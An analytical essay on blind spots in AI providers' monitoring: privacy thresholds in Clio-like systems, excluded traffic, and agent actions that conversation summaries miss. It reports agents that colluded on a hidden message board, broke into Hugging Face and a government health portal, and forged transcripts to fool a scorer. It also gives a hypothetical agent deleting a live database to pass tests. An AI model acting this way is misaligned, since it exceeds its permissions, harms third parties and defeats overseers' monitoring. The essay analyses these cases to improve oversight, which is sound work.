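To extend the inequality to a group, we apply it once for each person added, which is called group privacy. Each step multiplies the limit by another e^ε, so the limit for m people is roughly e^(mε) × f, plus a few small terms in δ. With ε = 1 and f = 0.1%, the limit is about 15% for five people and about 40% for six. For seven, it exceeds 100% and no longer restricts anything.

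Privacy thresholds hide what a few people do because they are meant to keep reports from revealing any one person's behaviour. If one person's behaviour reliably triggered a report, anyone who read it would learn that such a person was in the data. Better clustering or a more capable model can't remove this limit.

An analyst can raise the limit by accepting more false reports. At a false-report rate of 1%, the limit for one person rises to 2.7%, and for five people the formula no longer restricts detection. But at that rate, an analysis that looked for 1,000 behaviours, none of which occurred, would produce about ten false reports per run. A larger ε also raises the limit, but it weakens the privacy guarantee.

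The formula gives only an upper limit, so a working system may detect much less than it allows.

### What Urania loses in practice

*Urania* shows how much detail such a system loses. Like Clio, its system first turns conversations into summaries and embeddings. It then runs a version of k-means that adds random noise and outputs only the cluster centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.

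For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Another model writes the cluster's description from these keywords alone. Because the keywords are already protected, nothing this model writes can weaken the privacy guarantee.

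A rare topic can disappear at each of these stages. The private versions of the keyword list start from words chosen for individual conversations, keep those that occur often enough, and reduce them to about 200. If a rare topic's keywords aren't among the 200, the final description can't mention it, even if the topic has its own cluster.

The paper compares Urania with a simplified imitation of Clio on public chatbot conversations. In the table below, ε is the sum of the amounts for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list. Topic overlap measures how closely the topics found in the two sets of descriptions agree. The last column shows how often a language model chose Urania's description of a conversation over the imitation's.

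| Setting | Total ε | Topic overlap | Average similarity of descriptions | Urania preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | unlimited | 0.907 | 0.759 | not given |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 | 0.749 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 | 0.748 | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 | 0.774 | 64% |

At the high-privacy setting, almost all the topic overlap is gone, and the number of clusters falls to 300, from about 3,700 at the very low setting. The guarantee at this setting is still fairly loose. With ε = 5, the formula allows an analysis to detect a single conversation up to 15% of the time, at a false-report rate of 0.1%. With ε = 17, it sets no useful limit, but Urania still recovers fewer topics than it does without privacy. Much of the loss therefore comes from how Urania works, and a better design might avoid some of it.

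The clustering step seems to cause most of the loss in topic coverage. The noise added to cluster sizes is small. At the setting used, it changes a size by at most two conversations about 93% of the time. *Urania* attributes the loss to the private version of k-means, which produces fewer usable centres as privacy increases and puts some of them so far from the data that no conversation joins them. Between the very low and low privacy settings, the number of descriptions falls by only 11%, but topic overlap falls by 36%. The paper suggests that the algorithm may systematically exclude some kinds of conversation, though the tests can't show which.

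The two right-hand columns barely reflect this loss. The similarity score compares each of Urania's descriptions with the closest one from the imitation of Clio, so a system that described a few common topics well and omitted everything else would score well. The preference test has a related weakness, because most randomly chosen conversations are about common topics. In a separate test, a model rated both systems below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so a preference for Urania doesn't mean its descriptions were good.

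Urania protects individual conversations rather than people. If someone has five conversations about the same thing, the group limit applies, which at ε = 1 is 15% instead of 0.27%. Frequent users therefore get less protection and are easier to detect. The paper leaves protecting a user's entire history as an open problem. Such protection would hide a customer with 50,000 conversations as thoroughly as someone with one, which would improve privacy but make automated misuse harder to find.

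### Informal protections can hide rare cases and still leak

Informal protections avoid some of these losses, but experiments show that they can fail to protect people. In Mehta's experiment, the summaries of nearly every cluster with planted strings contained at least one of those strings. He then set a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and used a program to find and replace patterns such as email addresses in the summaries. After that, no planted string appeared in the published summaries.

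The defences also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%. The missing clusters were small and together held about 7% of the planted strings. Mehta had distributed the strings at random, so these clusters probably held a similar share of the conversations. A provider could therefore report that its statistics cover 93% of conversations even though it has deleted two fifths of the subjects.

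Mehta didn't test the minimum cluster size and the redaction program separately, but his figures suggest that the minimum did little to stop the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings, and only two clusters with planted strings hadn't leaked in the earlier run. If the clusters and summaries were otherwise the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would still have leaked with the minimum alone. A minimum cluster size doesn't stop a summary from quoting a conversation in a large cluster.

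The redaction program's success against the planted strings is unsurprising, because Mehta included similar patterns in its list. He acknowledges that such programs miss descriptions that identify someone without using a standard format. His minimum cluster size also counted conversations rather than users, so one user could have supplied every conversation in a cluster. And because his summaries quoted users directly, the leak rate is weak evidence of how often Clio would fail.

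In *CLIOPATRA*, researchers ran their own copy of Clio and attacked it with planted conversations, using invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. The planted conversations were meant to be grouped with the target's chat, so that the cluster could reach the minimum size with only one genuine user in it. In up to 65% of cases, the cluster's description revealed the target's medical history. The study also found that a model could not reliably check the descriptions for private information.

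Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult for what the attacker would gain, because it publishes the sampling period only after a study, and planted conversations would have to be selected in a random sample and then pass a human review. *CLIOPATRA* replies that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the study's design in advance, and that a privacy test should assume a stronger attacker than the most practical one.

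Sampling gives people some protection. If a study samples 1% of conversations, someone with a single relevant conversation has a 99% chance of being left out, however many conversations an attacker plants. But someone with 100 has a 63% chance that at least one is included. Anthropic's confidence seems reasonable for most occasional users, but the threshold can't guarantee their privacy if an attacker can fill the rest of a cluster.

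### Safety runs without thresholds

The main reply to concerns about hidden misuse is that when Anthropic runs the analysis for safety, it removes both the thresholds and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues add that these staff can use a feature called "traces" to open representative examples from a cluster, and that designated reviewers may read flagged conversations in a secure environment.

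This keeps five clusters filled by one account in the results and lets staff see that the account is responsible for all of them. In one case that Tamkin and colleagues describe, Clio showed a large amount of suspicious traffic from several accounts. Investigators found that the account owners were reselling access to Claude without permission, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A research run might have deleted this pattern, depending on the number of accounts and the minimum in use.

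Leaving out the privacy check also preserves detail about larger groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards may hide clusters about some public figures or organisations. If hundreds of people used Claude to impersonate the same election official, they could pass an account threshold, but the privacy check might still remove the official's identity from the research description, or remove the description altogether. Investigators would need to know who the official was to warn them.

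Safety runs also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Based on Clio's manual review, a suspicious cluster of 100 conversations would include about three that don't belong there, and some of the others might be innocent too. Tamkin and colleagues recognise this risk and say that Anthropic doesn't take automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone. That reduces the chance of a wrongful ban, but a reviewer may still have to read a private conversation to find out it is harmless.

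Users also have to trust the company to follow its own rules. In a research run, the system deletes small clusters before an analyst can see them, but in a safety run, users depend on limits to who has access, what staff may look for and how long the company keeps the data. A system that can find a few people planning a fraud can also identify those who asked about a stigmatised illness. Tamkin and colleagues list misuse that interferes with privacy or civil liberties among the risks of such tools.

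This extra access mainly benefits the company. Outside researchers still receive results with thresholds applied, and the public learns about the misuse Anthropic chooses to describe. An independent researcher who finds no sign of a behaviour in the published clusters can't check whether a safety run found it.

Dropping the threshold doesn't recover cases that the sample missed. It helps a lot in the example with 300 people and a 1% sample, where about 95% of samples include at least one of them but only 0.1% include the 10 or more needed to pass the threshold. If only one person shows the behaviour, there is still a 99% chance that the sample won't include them.

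The three or so cases that enter the sample can still be hidden in a cluster of ordinary conversations, with or without a threshold. Without a threshold to remove small clusters, investigators can ask for much smaller ones, but dividing a million conversations into groups of three would produce about 333,000 descriptions. They could sort these by a model's rating of how worrying the conversations are, but that would help only if the model detected the danger in each one.

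## Which conversations are never analysed?

Sampling, clustering and privacy thresholds only affect conversations that a provider has decided to analyse, and much of its traffic may not be among them. Some customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep their conversations, and other companies hold some of the records. In one case, a software setting kept 133 million exchanges out of Anthropic's monitoring for eleven months.

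### Coverage by type of traffic

Published studies cover consumer chat best. For *Clio*, Tamkin and colleagues used conversations from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai. They excluded Team and Enterprise accounts, which organisations buy for their staff, and all customers of the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* has the same exclusions. OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), also covers only consumer accounts.

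Both Anthropic papers say the aim was to study how individuals use Claude, and leaving out businesses makes sense for that purpose. The exclusion is harder to defend when the subject is AI at work, because work is most likely to happen on business accounts.

Anthropic has since widened its coverage. In the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, it reported for the first time on a large fraction of the traffic it receives directly through its API. The following edition used one million chats and one million API transcripts from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. By June 2026, Anthropic was also reporting on sessions with its agent products Claude Code and Cowork.

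The API figures cover only "first-party" traffic, which Anthropic defines as API traffic routed directly through Anthropic. Many businesses instead use Claude through another company's cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock, which doesn't count as first-party. A bank that uses Claude this way would be missing from the figures even if it kept every record.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic also runs Clio on a subset of first-party API traffic when it investigates misuse. Anthropic excludes certain accounts from these runs, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after processing them. The paper includes no results from API traffic, so outsiders can't tell how large the subset was or what Anthropic found in it.

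Under zero data retention, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider has nothing to summarise and cluster later. These contracts don't always cover all of a customer's traffic, so the provider may store some of it. Anthropic says on a help page that its agreements normally exclude beta products and Claude for Work, and that it keeps files uploaded through one of its API features until the customer deletes them.

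Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the extreme case. Someone who runs such a model on their own computers sends the developer nothing. If Anthropic bans a person who then switches to a model they run themselves, their new conversations don't appear in any provider's records.

| Type of traffic | Published usage studies | What the provider can analyse for safety |
|---|---|---|
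| Consumer chat | Included | Stored conversations |
| Team and Enterprise accounts | Excluded from *Clio* and the first Economic Index paper | Stored conversations, unless the customer has zero data retention |
| Direct API | Included in the Economic Index since September 2025 | Stored requests, of which Clio has covered a subset |
| Claude through another company's cloud | Outside the first-party API figures | Depends on who keeps the records and who may scan them |
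| Zero data retention | Excluded from *Clio* | Each request as it arrives, without a history |
| Open-weight models run privately | None | Nothing |

### What exclusion does to an estimate

Suppose a provider can analyse 40% of its conversations and finds a behaviour in 1 in 10,000 of them. Let v be the visible share of traffic, r the rate in that share, and q the unknown rate in the rest. The overall prevalence is

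v × r + (1 − v) × q.

The visible conversations contribute 0.4 × 0.0001, or 0.004%. The hidden ones contribute 0.6 × q, where q could be anything from zero to one. Without further assumptions, the overall prevalence is between 0.004% and 60.004%.

| Assumed rate in the hidden traffic | Overall prevalence | Cases in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0.004% | 4,000 |
| Same as in the visible traffic | 0.01% | 10,000 |
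| 10 times as high | 0.064% | 64,000 |
| 100 times as high | 0.604% | 604,000 |
| Every conversation | 60.004% | 60,004,000 |

The last row is very implausible, but the visible data can't rule it out, so any narrower range depends on assumptions about the hidden traffic. Reporting 1 in 10,000 as the rate for the whole service assumes that the hidden traffic has the same rate as the rest.

Analysing more of the visible conversations wouldn't narrow the range, because the calculation above already treats their rate as exactly known. Even a small random sample of the hidden conversations would make it much narrower than the current 60 percentage points. If a reviewer checked 300 of them and found no cases, the rule of three would limit q to about 1% and the overall prevalence to about 0.6%. If the reviewer checked 30,000 and found none, the upper limit on q would fall to 1 in 10,000.

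A random sample would be hard to get, though. A provider could ask customers with zero data retention to volunteer some conversations, but the ones who agreed would probably be those with the least to hide. Clio's safety runs on API traffic have a similar limitation: they can reveal misuse in the accounts they cover, but they can't be used to estimate misuse across all API customers unless Anthropic chose those accounts at random.

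The visible share of traffic also depends on the unit of counting. If an API customer sends 10,000 separate requests to sort 10,000 emails, an analyst could count one job or 10,000 conversations. That choice would change every figure in the table.

### Why the excluded traffic is likely to differ

Businesses that use the API can write their own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any message from a user, so two products built on the same model can behave quite differently. Much API use is also automated, with software sending the requests and no person reading each reply.

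Anthropic's own comparisons suggest that Claude's success rate falls faster with task length on the API than in chat. In the data from November 2025, The Decoder reports, Claude succeeded at about 60% of API requests for tasks that would take a person under an hour, and about 45% for tasks over five hours. The API success rate fell to 50% at around 3.5 hours, while Anthropic estimated that the chat rate would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to users' ability to correct Claude's course during a conversation.

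Claude judged the transcripts, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But if users correct many of Claude's mistakes in chat, chat data would make automated work look better than it is, because nobody corrects the mistakes there.

The June 2026 edition has similar evidence about agents. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when they wanted the same kind of output. For example, the median session that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

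Model choice could explain part of the gap, since 54% of Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations with the smaller Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points.

All these comparisons are between types of traffic that Anthropic can see, so they don't measure what happens at a bank with zero data retention. Still, the bank's automated traffic probably resembles visible API traffic more than it resembles recipe requests on Claude.ai.

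Work also moves from one type of traffic to another. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coding tasks continued to shift from Claude.ai, where people mostly work alongside Claude, to more automated use of the API. A study that covered only chat would show this as a decline in coding. If a kind of misuse moved to the API, the study would show an apparent decline in that too, which could be mistaken for a success of the provider's safeguards.

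It is less clear whether misuse is more common in the excluded traffic. There are good reasons to expect less of it, since providers know who their large business customers are, and an employee who used a company account to plan a crime would risk both their job and discovery by the company's security team. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions cases of misuse in which someone had stolen or misappropriated an enterprise customer's credentials, so the customer's good reputation was no protection.

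Unlike deliberate misuse, model misbehaviour doesn't require a dishonest user. An agent can exceed its instructions even at a very careful bank. The hidden traffic may well have less deliberate misuse per conversation and more misbehaviour by agents. If so, it would be wrong to use the same adjustment factor for both.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic no longer offered zero data retention for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To use them on any platform, customers had to allow all prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

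Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) justifies the change by pointing to attacks that become visible only across many requests. Under the policy, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data stays with the cloud company.

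In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Bloomberg's Metz quotes an Anthropic report in which the company predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar policy.

According to Anthropic, many regulated customers accepted the safety argument but still found it difficult to use the models. A bank that let Anthropic store its data would have to notify its own clients, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Human review was also a problem, because many of these businesses have to control who sees privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. They already had staff trained and cleared to read such material, and they wanted those people to review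 any flags.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that period should be 30 days. If an attacker waited 31 days between steps and no single step raised a flag, Anthropic would never have two steps in storage at once.

OpenAI kept offering zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) described a system OpenAI was testing with early customers. The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or responses. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys the customer controls. Metz reports that OpenAI was also testing a way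 to hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them.

In September, Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. For the several weeks or months until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. This was a considerable concession, since Anthropic had introduced storage because checking requests one at a time wasn't enough.

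### What Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets Anthropic see

The system entered public beta on 23 November 2026. Customers of the Mythos and Fable models must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. "Zero data retention" now means that Anthropic retains nothing, although a full record exists in the customer's account.

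Anthropic's software searches these records for patterns of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or signs of stolen credentials. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service would run the software in occasional 15-minute scans. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

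When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to the technology journalist Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the case includes the type of harm, the case's status and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. The case contains no prompts or responses. The customer's staff investigate and report back to Anthropic.

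In its September announcement, Anthropic said that flags would go directly to customers and that its own employees wouldn't need to review them. According to Metz's November account, Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the related data. Abdullahi describes what Anthropic receives as monitoring metadata. So the company may learn that its software has flagged a certain kind of misuse at a certain customer, but it can't read the conversation to check whether the flag is correct.

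How customers check is also not entirely clear. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian report based partly on Anthropic's documentation, says the stored records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that even the customer's staff can't read directly. Abdullahi, however, writes that security teams review the flagged transcripts. Both accounts could be correct if teams use the identification numbers to look up conversations in logs they keep separately. A customer without such logs would then have little to investigate.

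Several things remain invisible to Anthropic:

- It has to rely on customers to learn how many flags were correct. If a customer never reports back, or misjudges a case, Anthropic can't correct the result by reading the transcript.
- It can't examine what the software missed. Anthropic doesn't use the data to train its classifiers, so a missed attack at one customer won't directly improve detection at another.
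- According to Exame, the system covers requests through Anthropic's main API for messages, but not automatically uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions with agents that Anthropic hosts.
- The records are for automated safety monitoring only, so they can't enter studies of how people use Claude.

The arrangement also makes customers mainly responsible for investigating themselves. That works well if an outsider has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but less well if the customer's own management is responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's alert is some protection in that case, since a customer with many unresolved alerts would stand out, but Anthropic would still lack the evidence to tell whether the customer was guilty or the classifier was raising false alarms.

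This is probably better at detecting misuse than checking each request and discarding it. It is hard to judge how much better from the customer statements in Anthropic's announcement. The customers praise the control it gives businesses over their data, which businesses had asked for, but none reports how much misuse the system caught.

### The contractor conversations

The largest known gap in Anthropic's monitoring involved contractors whom the company pays to talk to its models and rate the answers. For eleven months, Anthropic ran their conversations without its safeguards against biological weapons. Customers' privacy was not the reason for the gap, which Anthropic disclosed on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose.

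The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms that collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

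The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers received no flags from this traffic, so Anthropic could investigate it later only by going back to the raw transcripts. The contractors had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic says in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have been hired, for instance to do red-teaming (deliberately trying to get harmful answers from a model).

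After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on topics with both harmless and harmful uses.

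Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review somewhat supports this because it covered all the traffic, not just a sample, so it could have found even a single case.

The review is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. A malicious contractor in a red-teaming role could have passed off questions about weapons as part of the job, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from that work. They found nothing concerning in those 30, but at 95% confidence, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. Anthropic could have removed this uncertainty by reading the other 348, which would have been a small task compared with screening 133 million exchanges.

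The result also depends on how many harmful transcripts Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag. It judged the contractors' messages, so it could have missed a contractor who asked innocent-looking questions and received dangerous answers.

The Next Web describes a second failure involving the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological classifiers that block requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then access had been possible for several weeks.

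These discoveries led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk as of February 2026 from "very low" to "low". In its first Risk Report, published that month while the gap was still open, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now also believes there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

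## What do agents do that a conversation summary does not show?

A provider can miss what an agent did even when it stores and analyses every session. In a chat, the model can act only through its replies, and the transcript contains all of them. An agent also runs commands, changes files and contacts other computers. It may take hundreds of these actions, known as tool calls, after a single request, and a summary of the conversation may not mention any of them.

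Aggregate analysis can miss an agent's actions in three ways. A summary of the user's request may leave out an action that the transcript records. The action may affect someone else's system, where the provider can't see the result. Or several agents may each do part of the work, so no single transcript contains all of it.

### One harmful command among 400

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in the shop's payment software. The agent makes 400 tool calls, mostly to read files, edit code and run the tests. Some tests fail because of old orders in a database, so at call 287 the agent deletes those orders, mistaking the live database for a test copy. The shop loses the records of 40,000 purchases. The tests now pass, and the developer thanks the agent and closes the session.

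The developer could easily have missed call 287. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who have used it about 750 times do so in over 40%.

Suppose the provider analyses the session using a facet for the task the user wants done. The model describes the task as fixing failing tests in an online shop's payment code, and the session joins a cluster called "Debug and repair failing software tests". Both descriptions are accurate, but they omit the deletion because the user never asked for it. A more capable model wouldn't help, since it would correctly give the same description.

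Asking what the agent did would help only a little. An answer of about 50 words that gave every tool call equal space would give call 287 an eighth of a word. The model has to choose what to mention, and it may leave out the deletion because it looks like routine tidying. Asking whether the agent deleted anything without being told to would work better, but the analyst would have to think of deletions in advance, and in another session the harm might be a leaked password or an email to the wrong person.

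Even someone who read call 287 might not recognise the harm. The transcript contains the command and the database's reply that it removed 40,000 rows, and it would look the same if the database had been a disposable copy. The provider may find out only if the shop notices the loss and complains.

The agent could also have split the job by finding the address of the database and asking a second agent to clear out the old orders there. The first agent's transcript would then contain no deletion, and the second agent's would show it following a clear instruction. To understand what happened, an analyst would need both transcripts and would need to know they belong together.

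| How the harm is lost | What the provider has | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The summary covers only the request | The full command | A question about the agent's actions |
| The effect is on an outside system | The command and the system's reply | Information from the system's owner |
| Several agents share the work | Fragments in separate transcripts | A way to join the transcripts |

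### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found each other on a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

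OpenAI had logged most of this. METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimates that its set of transcripts contains a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts include the models' reasoning, which is the text a model writes as it works through a problem. This reasoning was often blunt. On discovering the board, one agent wrote, "We've found other agents!" But OpenAI took weeks to understand what was happening, according to the dates in its report.

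| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message for other agents | None reported |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents probing the internal network | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
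| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the service that hosts the board | Staff find a serious compromise, repair the service and resume testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None reported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff investigate |
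| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | It informs Hugging Face and stops the tests |

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from monitoring OpenAI's computers and networks, not from analysing what the agents had written. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems and about eight weeks after an internal team had seen the message board.

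Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It uses a language model to sort through its security records, and this system detected the intrusion within about five days of the first break-in. The company then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had done, but wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

For several days, Hugging Face knew about the damage, while OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents that caused it. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. The companies discovered the connection three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two compared what they knew.

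Some of the delay came after staff had detected warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using an improvised message board. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the board's significance by early July, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

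### What aggregate analysis would have shown

A request facet would have been almost useless for identifying the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face. All the agents had the same kind of assignment, so each summary would have been about exploiting a flaw in a particular program, whether or not the agent did so.

The agents on the message board weren't too rare to notice. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were 6%, enough to fill twelve clusters of 100. A facet recording whether each agent had communicated with anyone outside its task might well have exposed them. Once OpenAI knew about the board, it could find 1,196 of the transcripts with a text search for the board's location.

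Individual transcripts would still have been hard to interpret, because the agents divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent, sometimes through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. Someone who read only one of these transcripts might see an agent running a small technical test that another agent had requested.

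Counting incidents can also hide a change in their severity. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, looking for agents that had communicated without permission. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply.

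We can't tell from this how often customers' agents do such things. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when it ran them with the instructions and software from its commercial products. The impossible tasks also mattered. They made up 22% of the test if we count every unsolved task as impossible, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

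### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This time it took much longer for anyone to notice. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its abilities. When the website blocked some of the information, the agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

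A request facet would have described this session as research into public spending on medicines, which is accurate and sounds harmless. That description would have left out the agent's access to an outside system. Government systems failed to detect the breach too, and Australia's investigation will also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

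OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while investigating misaligned behaviour by its models. It had kept enough of a record to find the access, but nobody had looked for it before then. The affected agency learned of it only when OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

This case shows why it matters how long a provider keeps its records. If OpenAI had deleted unflagged sessions after 30 days, as Anthropic does for customers of its most capable models, the transcript would have been gone by 18 July, and a review in August would not have found it.

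Like the Hugging Face attack, this happened in a test, so it doesn't show how often agents break into websites while working for customers. But the assignment was much more ordinary than an ExploitGym task. Many customers ask agents to look up public statistics, and a website can refuse the agent access during any such job.

### Gaps and forgeries in the transcript

So far we have assumed that the transcript is an accurate record of what the agent did. In the Hugging Face case this was mostly true, but METR found gaps. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's computing environment had restarted, and some seemed to end early. Agents had also communicated through other websites, and the copy of the message board didn't include those messages.

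Some agents falsified their own records. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain at least one such forgery. All the forgeries it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it notes that a good enough forgery might not be visible in the transcript at all.

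OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, in which none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different copies of the record, but neither explains the difference. METR also can't rule out that agents changed messages on the board on 19 July, when the agents had gained extensive control over the system that stored the messages and OpenAI had not yet copied it.

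Any method that relies on transcripts, including aggregate analysis, has this weakness. A provider can reduce it by keeping an independent record that the agent can't access, such as a log of network traffic.

### Classifying tool calls one at a time

One way to avoid missing an agent's actions when a summary focuses on the user's request is to analyse the actions directly. For its autonomy study, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude used each call and its context, such as the system prompt and the conversation up to that point, to rate the call's risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. The system then clustered similar actions and averaged the ratings for each cluster.

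This reveals behaviour that a request facet would probably miss. Of the clusters Anthropic lists, the one with the highest average risk (6.0) involved code for stealing access keys, disguised as ordinary software features. In another, agents moved containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory. Claude judged only 0.8% of all actions to be irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample.

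But sampling individual tool calls instead of conversations makes rare actions a smaller share of the sample. If one session in 10,000 contains a single harmful call, and every session has 400 calls, then only one call in 4 million is harmful. A sample of a million calls would have a 78% chance of containing none. A sample of a million whole sessions would contain about 100 cases, but the provider would have to analyse 400 million calls to find them.

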